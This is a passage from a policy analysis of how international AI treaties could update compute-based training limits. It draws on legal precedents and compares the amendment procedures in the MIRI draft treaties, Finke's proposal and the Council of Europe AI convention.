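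The court held that the parties' decisions were not "law" that American courts could enforce. The judges thought that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional problems, because Congress would then have either given lawmaking power to an international body or let other governments help amend a treaty without the Senate's approval. They avoided ruling on those problems by reading the Protocol and the Clean Air Act as creating a political commitment, which governments enforce by negotiation. They gave the example of a treaty to save fuel whose parties later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, which nobody would think had changed American traffic law.

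*NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a comment on the international law blog Opinio Juris, questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments. There is good reason to doubt that they are, because the Protocol bans new production of methyl bromide except to the extent that the parties permit it. Without their decision, the United States would have broken the treaty by authorising any new production for 2005.

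The court did not decide whether adjustments are enforceable in court, because both sides agreed that the critical-use decisions were not adjustments. The Clean Air Act's definition of the Protocol expressly includes adjustments, which makes them easier to enforce, but the court's concern about delegation could apply to them too. The judges also said that the decisions filled gaps in the treaty rather than interpreting its words, so a court might give more weight to an agreed reading of an ambiguous term such as "training run". Judge Harry Edwards stressed in a separate opinion that the case did not settle whether an international tribunal's judgments bind American courts.

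Congress can decide how much power to give away when it writes the domestic law. For methyl bromide, it told the EPA to follow a schedule no stricter than the Protocol's as it stood on 21 October 1998. If the parties had later brought the phase-out forward, the United States would have had a new international duty, but the EPA would have needed new legislation to carry it out. Congress could treat an AI limit the same way. If the treaty limit were then tightened, American companies could legally keep training at the old limit, and the United States would be in breach of the treaty until Congress acted.

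### NATO's new strategy and the German parliament

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2001) gave the government more freedom. In April 1999 NATO's leaders adopted a new Strategic Concept that allowed for military operations in crises even when nobody had attacked a member. The German government approved it without asking the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. The PDS, a left-wing party, argued that the concept changed the NATO treaty and so needed parliament's consent.

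The court rejected the challenge. It accepted that crisis operations were an important expansion of NATO's tasks, but found that the leaders had not meant to amend the treaty and that the concept did not clearly contradict it. The court reasoned that when parliament approves a treaty, it also authorises the government to develop it within the treaty's programme. The government would exceed that authority if it departed from the treaty's essential structure or turned NATO away from keeping the peace.

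The judges recognised the danger that a series of such steps could change a treaty. They thought the Bundestag could protect itself, because it controls the budget, can question ministers and must approve any deployment of German troops. Critics were less confident. *Quo Vadis Democratic Control* describes the ruling as part of a wider loss of parliamentary control, and Sauer (2002), in *Die NATO und das Verfassungsrecht*, thought the court had missed a chance to strengthen parliament's role. The Federal Constitutional Court (2007) rejected a similar challenge over Germany's part in the NATO-led force in Afghanistan.

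The German safeguards would be weaker for an AI treaty. Germany could not send soldiers abroad under NATO's concept until the Bundestag had voted, but a lower training limit could take effect without any further German decision. Control of the budget would not help much either, because companies would bear most of the cost.

Both courts also considered decisions that their own governments had accepted. Neither had to rule on whether a country must follow a decision its government had voted against. That would be a harder case, because neither the parliament nor the government would have agreed to the change.

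### The Senate's condition

When the U.S. Senate (1997) approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it tried to protect its role in future amendments. It required the United States to vote at every amendment conference, and it required the president to submit to the Senate any amendment the conference adopts.

Together, these requirements give the Senate a veto. A no vote by the United States defeats an amendment. After a yes vote, the amendment cannot take effect for any state until the United States ratifies it, which requires the Senate's approval. The Senate passed the resolution by 74 votes to 26. In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) accepted the conditions but reserved the president's constitutional powers.

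The condition covers amendment conferences, not the faster procedure for technical changes to the annexes, so it did not require the Senate's approval when the parties added the Novichoks to Schedule 1. It also works only because the convention lets one party defeat an amendment. If an AI treaty allowed two-thirds of the parties to lower a limit, the Senate could order the president to vote no, but the other parties might still outvote the United States.

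Parliaments can limit their loss of control by choosing what they delegate. A parliament could let the treaty body offset improvements in algorithms but not go further. It could also require ministers to consult a parliamentary committee before each vote in the treaty body. Consultation would give parliament more influence than a right to reject the change afterwards, when the government would already have committed itself in front of other countries. It would add little delay if the treaty body circulated proposals a month or two before voting.

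### Would powerful states run the council?

A treaty body can act faster if a small council makes the decisions, and the MIRI draft provides for an Executive Council. But a few powerful states may dominate such a council. The clearest example is the UN Security Council, which can impose duties on every UN member and gives each of its five permanent members a veto.

Guzman cites a count of 477 resolutions that the Security Council has adopted under its strongest powers since 1946, only 21 of them during the Cold War. With few exceptions, the resolutions targeted small, weak or unpopular states. An AI council with permanent seats for the United States and China might likewise tighten the rules on other countries' developers but not on American and Chinese ones.

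Voting by economic weight can have a similar effect. Helfer notes that certain amendments to the rules of the International Monetary Fund bind every member if three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes, approve them. The United States has about 16% of the votes, so it can block any such amendment alone, while many smaller members together cannot.

The best reply is that powerful states have most of the influence without a council too. Krisch discusses competition law, where the United States and the European Union apply their own rules to foreign companies whose conduct affects their markets. Countries that make AI chips could similarly impose a training limit on others by refusing to sell them chips. A council would at least give smaller states votes and a right to see the evidence. Requiring every party's consent would not necessarily protect these states, since a large country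 can threaten a small one into agreeing. The United States, for example, threatened supporters of the Net-Zero Framework.

An AI treaty could let the full conference cancel a council decision by a simple majority within 60 days. If the decision applied in the meantime, the 60-day window would cause no delay, although developers would have to prepare for a limit that might not last. The conference should not be able to cancel only the parts that bind one country.

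### Can companies plan for a limit that moves?

AI companies commit money to chips and data centres long before they know what a treaty body will decide. A sudden cut in a treaty limit could make part of that investment much less valuable, and companies have no vote at the conference. The US Senate had a similar concern about the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it required the president to certify every year that the convention's limits on Schedule 1 chemicals were not significantly harming the legitimate business of American chemical, biotechnology and drug companies.

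Companies already operate under rules that change, however, and few governments promise an industry that its regulations will stay the same. A training limit would also still let AI companies use their chips to run permitted models for customers. Their strongest complaint would be about unexpected changes, which a treaty can address by publishing a formula for future limits. If the limit starts at 10^24 FLOP and will fall by a factor of two to four a year, a developer knows that it will be between 6.3 × 10^22 and 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in two years. That range is wide but still useful for deciding whether to build a larger cluster.

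Exemptions for particular users would be harder to manage. The EPA invited applications for methyl bromide exemptions in May 2002, but the parties did not decide on them until March 2004, after a deadlock the previous November. Over a 22-month delay like that, a training limit would loosen by a factor of about 7.5 at g = 3. AI developers would also have a strong incentive to describe their next model as a critical use.

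A simpler form of relief would let companies finish training runs they had started, much as SOLAS often exempts existing ships from new structural rules. Without a cut-off date, companies would rush to start large runs before a lower limit took effect. The exemption should therefore cover only runs that companies had reported to inspectors before anyone proposed the change.

### If a leading AI state opts out

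Letting states opt out of a change fully answers the objection that they would be bound without their consent, and in some fields opting out does little harm. For example, when the United States rejected the amended International Health Regulations, other countries could still follow them and benefit from one another's reports.

Bodansky and the economist Scott Barrett classify shared global benefits by whose efforts determine the result. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions depends on the total effort, so if a country with 20% of emissions stays out, the others can still deliver much of the benefit. Eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least, because the disease can spread again from there.

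A training limit is closer to disease eradication, because the party with the highest limit determines the largest training run allowed anywhere. If 149 parties accept a cut from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP and one does not, the largest permitted run is still 10^24 FLOP. The cut still has some value, because fewer developers can train models that large and there are fewer copies to steal. But if the leading AI companies are in the state that stays out, the cut doesn't cover the models most likely to be dangerous.

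Opting out would also give that state an advantage large enough to tempt its competitors to do the same. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year (g = 3), developers under the lower limit would need about 2.1 years of algorithmic progress to match a model trained with ten times as much compute. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. If the United States opted out of a tenfold cut that China accepted, its lead could grow by up to two years.

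Banning opt-outs is risky because a state that objects to a new limit may withdraw from the treaty. It would then be free of the old limit too, which it would still have to observe if it had opted out. Finke expects governments to avoid or violate an agreement that leaves them too little control, and recommends a right to withdraw on four months' notice. Four months is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading AI data centre. A treaty without opt-outs therefore needs the leading AI states' support for each large cut, even if the voting rule does not require it.

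One compromise would let a leading state opt out of the cut but release the other parties from it if the state did so. None of them would then fall behind by accepting a lower limit. The state would in effect have a veto, but would have to use it openly and take the blame for ending the cut for everyone.

### What the safeguards cost

Drafters can make a treaty body's power to bind states more acceptable by restricting its use. Each restriction makes the treaty slower to update or the parties' duties less uniform.

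| Safeguard | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A range for the number | Parliaments know how far it can move | Ratification once the limit reaches the edge |
| A higher majority | Fewer governments can lose the vote | A smaller group can block a change |
| A notice period | Time to prepare or object | The old limit loosens by about 10% a month at g = 3 |
| An opt-out | No state has to accept a change | Different limits for different parties |
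| Reasons and judicial review | Protection against arbitrary decisions | Possibly years, if a court case suspends the change |
| Temporary effect | The parties can reconsider | Repeated votes and less certainty |
| Easier tightening than loosening | Protection against a hasty increase | Slow correction of a limit that is too strict |

A range would most directly answer the complaint that consent was too vague. The council would soon reach the end of a fixed range, but the range could move with a formula. The treaty might let the council set the limit between half and twice the figure the formula gives. If the limit began at 10^24 FLOP and the estimate of g was 3 each year, the council could choose any value from about 5.6 × 10^22 to 2.2 × 10^23 after two years. Any limit outside that range would need ratification. A parliament could then see in advance how much discretion it was giving the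 council.

Requiring a higher majority protects large groups of countries better than it protects the few countries a limit would affect most. If all 150 parties vote, 51 can block a change that needs two-thirds, 38 can block one that needs three-quarters, and 16 can block one that needs nine-tenths. Even under the nine-tenths rule, the United States and China could not block a change by themselves. But 16 countries with no AI industry could use that rule to hold up an urgent cut to a limit and win concessions on something else.

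A treaty body can allow for the notice period when it sets a new limit. Suppose the parties want a limit equivalent to today's 10^24 FLOP and must give six months' notice. At g = 3, they should adopt a figure of about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which will be right when it takes effect. Until then, the old limit will continue to loosen.

A duty to publish reasons delays a decision only by the weeks it takes to write them, and it makes it harder for a council to present a political choice as a technical one. Judicial review can take much longer. If a case suspended a cut, the old limit would keep loosening, so the cut should stay in force while judges consider it. A court should also be able to order a faster hearing, because a company could otherwise win its case only after its rivals had released their next models.

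Courts might review a treaty body's decisions even if the treaty doesn't provide for judicial review. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled EU measures that had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on the Security Council's orders. The judges objected that Kadi had never had a proper chance to answer the evidence. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to hear requests for removal from the sanctions list Kadi was on. If an AI treaty offered no hearing of its own, national courts could block its limits in some countries but not others, and the parties would lose the uniformity that binding decisions were meant to provide.

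Temporary changes suit emergencies, because governments may accept a cut for six months that they would refuse to make permanent. But if a temporary limit of 10^23 FLOP lapsed and the old limit of 10^24 returned, the permitted compute would rise tenfold overnight, and developers, knowing the date, could prepare for it. Returning to the old limit gradually over several months would reduce the jump and give the parties more time to adopt a lasting limit.

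If loosening a limit requires a larger majority than tightening it, as the original Montreal Protocol provided for one planned cut, governments might be unable to reverse a cut that proved unnecessary. To reduce that risk, the treaty could require a new vote after two years on any cut that went beyond the formula. The cut would lapse unless the ordinary majority voted to keep it.

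## How do published AI treaty drafts provide for updating?

The MIRI draft that Scher and colleagues published on 18 November 2025 has few of these safeguards but an unusually fast way to change its limits. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared two months earlier with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The two drafts start from the same training limits but have very different rules for changing them.

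### Four numbers that depend on one another

The MIRI draft has three limits on training and one on the size of chip clusters.

| Limit | Starting value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Bans larger training runs |
| Post-training threshold | 10^23 FLOP | Bans larger runs that train an existing model further |
| Monitored threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need approval and monitoring |
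| Cluster size | 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must be in monitored facilities |

The post-training threshold deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many are publicly downloadable, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could forbid large modifications.

The cluster limit supports the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working at 8-bit precision and half speed would take about a week to reach the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the strict threshold of 10^24. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the monitored threshold fairly easily, but not the strict one.

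If algorithms became 3.3 times as efficient, the parties would have to multiply all four numbers by 0.3 to keep the same protection. The training limits would become 3 × 10^23, 3 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and the cluster limit would be about five H100s. If they changed only the strict threshold, the other numbers would be out of date, much as Article 109 of the UN Charter was after the 1963 reform.

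The cluster limit is the hardest to lower, because small clusters are difficult to find. If g = 3, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. A faster amendment procedure would not help inspectors find every chip. This is one reason the draft also restricts research on algorithms.

That restriction covers improvements that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed. But twelve small discoveries that each cut the compute needed by 5% would together cut it by almost half.

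The draft handles new training methods better, because runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only whitelisted techniques. A new method stays illegal at that scale until someone approves it, so a slow update might keep out a useful method but would not let in a dangerous one. However, the draft defines training as optimising a model's parameters, so neither the whitelist nor the thresholds would cover a finished model that improved by consulting a library of saved methods.

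### Tests that inform changes

Article XIII lets the technical body test models trained within the treaty's limits. The results inform decisions on whether to revise the training thresholds, cluster size, inspection methods or research restrictions. The body chooses the tests and may replace them, so the treaty does not depend on any one benchmark.

The technical body would also have much better data than the UN's scientific panel on AI. Developers must report their code, training data and expected compute before any training run above 10^22 FLOP. The body could estimate g by comparing capabilities with compute, without relying on what companies chose to publish. It could also retest old models, since a new way of prompting can make a model more capable without further training.

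These estimates might still be too low. Developers can use only approved techniques in declared runs, so the tests would not show what a secret project could achieve with a banned algorithm. Article XIII also sets no schedule for testing and does not require anyone to act on the results.

### Who can change the limits?

Article III of the treaty creates an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. They appoint a Director-General by consensus to run the technical body. That body can change thresholds, technical definitions and inspection methods, but either council member can veto its decisions.

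The draft is somewhat unclear about how an ordinary change takes effect. Article IV states that the technical body "may modify" the thresholds under the process in Article III, but Article III describes the body as proposing changes. A new limit might apply until a council member vetoes it, or it might have to wait for the council. The draft sets no deadline for a veto.

The procedure for urgent changes is clearer. If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change a training threshold, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts thirty days and then needs the council's approval to continue. By comparison, the Novichok entries took six months to come into force after the parties adopted them.

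This speed would matter most after a sudden discovery. Scher and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which by one estimate reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years of progress at g = 3. To offset a discovery of that size, the Director-General would have to cut the strict threshold from 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

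An urgent change that lasts only thirty days is less useful for altering the cluster size, because it could lapse before many owners had complied. The draft gives governments 120 days to move their clusters into monitored facilities when the treaty begins, and most later transfers of chips need 14 days' notice.

### An urgent cut from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP

Suppose the technical body tests a model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and finds it as capable as models that used to need 10^24. On 1 March the Director-General lowers the strict threshold to 3 × 10^23. A company that had planned a run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP can no longer start it.

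The United States and China then have until 31 March to approve the cut. If China approves and the United States does not reply, the limit returns to 10^24, so the United States can block the cut without voting against it or giving a reason. It may also be able to block the cut before 31 March, because the draft gives each council member a veto over the technical body and makes no exception for urgent decisions.

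The company would lose little by waiting for the cut to lapse. With 10,000 H100s at 40% of their top speed, its run would take about 42 hours, so it could finish in the first days of April.

The Director-General might try to impose the same cut for another thirty days. The draft does not forbid this, but it would make the council's approval pointless, and the United States could veto it. Dismissing the Director-General requires consensus, so neither country could do it alone. Appointing a successor also requires consensus, so if the two governments could not agree on one, there might be nobody to use the urgent power.

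China would have one more option after the cut lapsed. Every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side may refuse, so the Chinese inspectors could turn down every run above 3 × 10^23 FLOP. This would be a crude way to update a treaty, because the draft gives inspectors no standard to apply and the Americans could retaliate against Chinese developers. Still, the company might be unable to train its model even if the council deadlocked.

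Scher and colleagues value consensus because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, but it also makes the limits equally hard to tighten. A deadlock over tightening would do little harm if the research restrictions stopped algorithmic progress. At g = 3, however, a 13-month deadlock would loosen the limit by as much as the failed cut would have tightened it.

Exemptions need less agreement than urgent cuts, which lapse after thirty days unless both governments approve them. The technical body can authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for uses that the Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology, and the exemption stands unless either government vetoes it on the council.

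### Amendments by two governments

The council can also amend the main articles. Under Article XIV, it must send a proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation, and the amendment takes effect when the council reaches consensus. Other parties can recommend amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them. The article requires no ratification or notice period and does not let a party opt out.

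Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that these revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but the clause requires the support of only two governments. In a treaty with 150 parties, the other 148 could all oppose an amendment and still be bound by it. The council could also use this procedure to increase its own powers. By contrast, the parties to SOLAS cannot use tacit acceptance to change the rules on tacit acceptance.

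Scher and colleagues argue for this arrangement on the grounds that an agreement can respond fastest when few governments have to approve a change, and that no AI agreement would work without the United States and China. Two governments can meet more quickly than 150, but if each has a veto, a change still has to wait until the more reluctant one agrees.

The other parties would also find it hard to leave. A government would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the draft would allow other states to respond with sabotage or military force. Strict exit rules make sense if one country's AI project could threaten everyone, but they weaken the usual argument that a government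 can withdraw if it dislikes an amendment.

American law could slow the procedure down. The Senate insisted on approving amendments to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it would probably want the same power over an AI treaty. If it had that power, an amendment the two governments had agreed to in a day might wait months for a Senate vote.

The council would have to hold a review conference every three years and invite all parties. The other governments could raise complaints there, but the conference could assess the treaty without being able to change it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the three-year interval may need to be shorter.

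### The September draft: majority rule for limits, a veto for amendments

The September 2025 draft would involve more governments in updates. All parties would belong to a conference that meets at least once a year and revises the annexes on the Executive Council's recommendation. The council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected from different regions.

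The Director-General has the same thirty-day power, but no single country can end an urgent cut. If the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. That majority is eight votes if all 15 members vote, or six if only ten do. Ten is the minimum attendance for a meeting. The permanent members have no vetoes.

Eight members could therefore keep the cut to 3 × 10^23 FLOP in force even if the United States and China both voted against it. Eight could also raise the limit to 10^25 if the Director-General proposed it. Oddly, exempting one kind of activity, such as medical research, would take more votes than raising the limit for everyone, because Article IV of the September draft requires two-thirds of the council, or ten of 15 votes, for an exemption.

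Majority rule prevents deadlock, but the two leading AI powers might ignore decisions on which the council outvoted them, and they might never join if they expected to lose such votes. The November draft gives them more reason to join, but it also lets either one block a lasting cut.

The September draft goes to the other extreme on amendments. Under its Article XIV, a third of the parties (50 in a treaty with 150) must support a proposal before anyone formally considers it, and then every party must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless any party rejects it within 90 days.

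This is a form of tacit acceptance, but blocking a change is much easier than under SOLAS, where more than a third of the parties must object.

The technical route covers "specific definitions and implementation methods", while changes to an article's basic purpose need an amendment. If some parties wanted to limit perplexity instead of FLOP, supporters would call this a new method of carrying out the same ban, which eight council members could approve, while opponents would call it a fundamental revision, which any party could block. The September draft does not specify who would settle the dispute, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its conference decide whether a disputed annex change is technical.

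### Oversight above a threshold

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, in which models above the compute threshold would face strict oversight rather than an automatic ban. Auditors would examine each of these models, along with the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

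This design would make updating easier because, as research advanced, the institutes could improve the audits without amending the treaty. The threshold would still have to be kept current, since a dangerous model just below an outdated threshold would escape the audit. The institutes would also have to agree on what risk was unacceptable. If one of them wanted to pause a foreign company's model, that company's government could easily dispute the tests.

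Among the other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, Miotti and Wasil set their threshold at 10^21 FLOP and the campaign group PauseAI sets its at 10^25. At g = 3, that gap equals more than eight years of algorithmic progress, so the choice of initial threshold could matter more than several years of updates.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues avoid the problem by setting limits in words. Only a joint international laboratory could build models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could build those above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety measures existed. These words would not go out of date, but governments would have to decide which models they described, so they would disagree about how to apply the treaty rather than how to amend it.

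### Conditions for raising a limit

Finke considers how a limit on AI should eventually be relaxed. None of the treaties Finke surveys, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, specifies conditions that would end the whole treaty. Finke recommends starting with a fixed period and setting up a new organisation at its beginning to work out the conditions under which AI development could safely continue. The training limit would rise each time developers or governments met a condition.

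Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in order of importance: how accurately a condition reflects the real risk, how much control it leaves to governments, how easily they can verify it, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties. Accuracy and ease of verification often conflict. For example, the end of a fixed term is easy to verify but does not show that AI has become safer.

A council of experts could decide whether to approve each increase. Finke expects governments to be wary of a general estimate of the risk of catastrophe, because they may be more or less cautious than the experts or worry about different dangers. The experts could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. This would leave the experts less discretion, but AI companies would have a strong incentive to satisfy the wording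 of each condition whether or not the result was safe.

Scher and colleagues also suggest conditions for lifting their ban, including a record of solving AI alignment problems over several years. But they leave these conditions out of the draft articles, so the ban would last until the council agreed to change it. Finke's plan provides such conditions, but only for raising the limit. Unless someone had lowered it, the limit would already have become much looser by the end of the fixed period.

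Finke also says that an outdated treaty might end without any such clause. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows a party to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, though only under narrow conditions. Finke thinks such a change might occur if a country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties.

### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have negotiated one binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty requires parties to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

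The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, but only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May. The legal publisher LexBlog explains that the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. Even if four more signatories had ratified in mid-December 2026, the convention would not have taken effect until April 2027.

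Amending it would be harder still. Under Article 28, the Committee of Ministers, which represents the organisation's member states, must approve an amendment after hearing the opinion of the conference of the parties. The amendment takes effect thirty days after every party has accepted it. Non-members such as Canada and Japan have no vote in the Committee of Ministers, but once they became parties they could block an amendment by not accepting it.

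This matters less than it would for a limit on AI training, because the convention contains broad principles and no compute thresholds. The conference can recommend how to interpret them, and each government can update its own laws. The EU, for example, has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, so it can change the details by amending the Act.

The drawback is that governments may apply the same principles very differently. They can tolerate different rules on explaining an automated decision, but a training limit would achieve little if each government set its own.

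### Who could change what

The table compares the procedures for which the drafts and the convention give enough detail.

| Text | Change | Who decides | How soon | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, November 2025 | Urgent change to a limit | Director-General, then the United States and China by consensus | At once, but for only 30 days without approval | All parties |
| MIRI draft, November 2025 | Other technical change | Technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes it | No set time | All parties |
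| MIRI draft, November 2025 | Amendment | The United States and China by consensus | As soon as they agree | All parties |
| September 2025 draft | Urgent change to a limit | Director-General, then a council majority | At once, but for only 30 days without approval | All parties |
| September 2025 draft | Other technical change | Council majority if consensus fails | A vote after 24 hours without consensus | All parties |
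| September 2025 draft | Amendment | Every party, with silence counting as acceptance if the council recommends it | 90 days with a council recommendation | All parties |
| Finke's proposal | Increase in the training limit | New organisation sets the conditions | After a fixed period, once a condition is met | All parties |
| Council of Europe convention | Amendment | Committee of Ministers, then every party | 30 days after the last acceptance | All parties |
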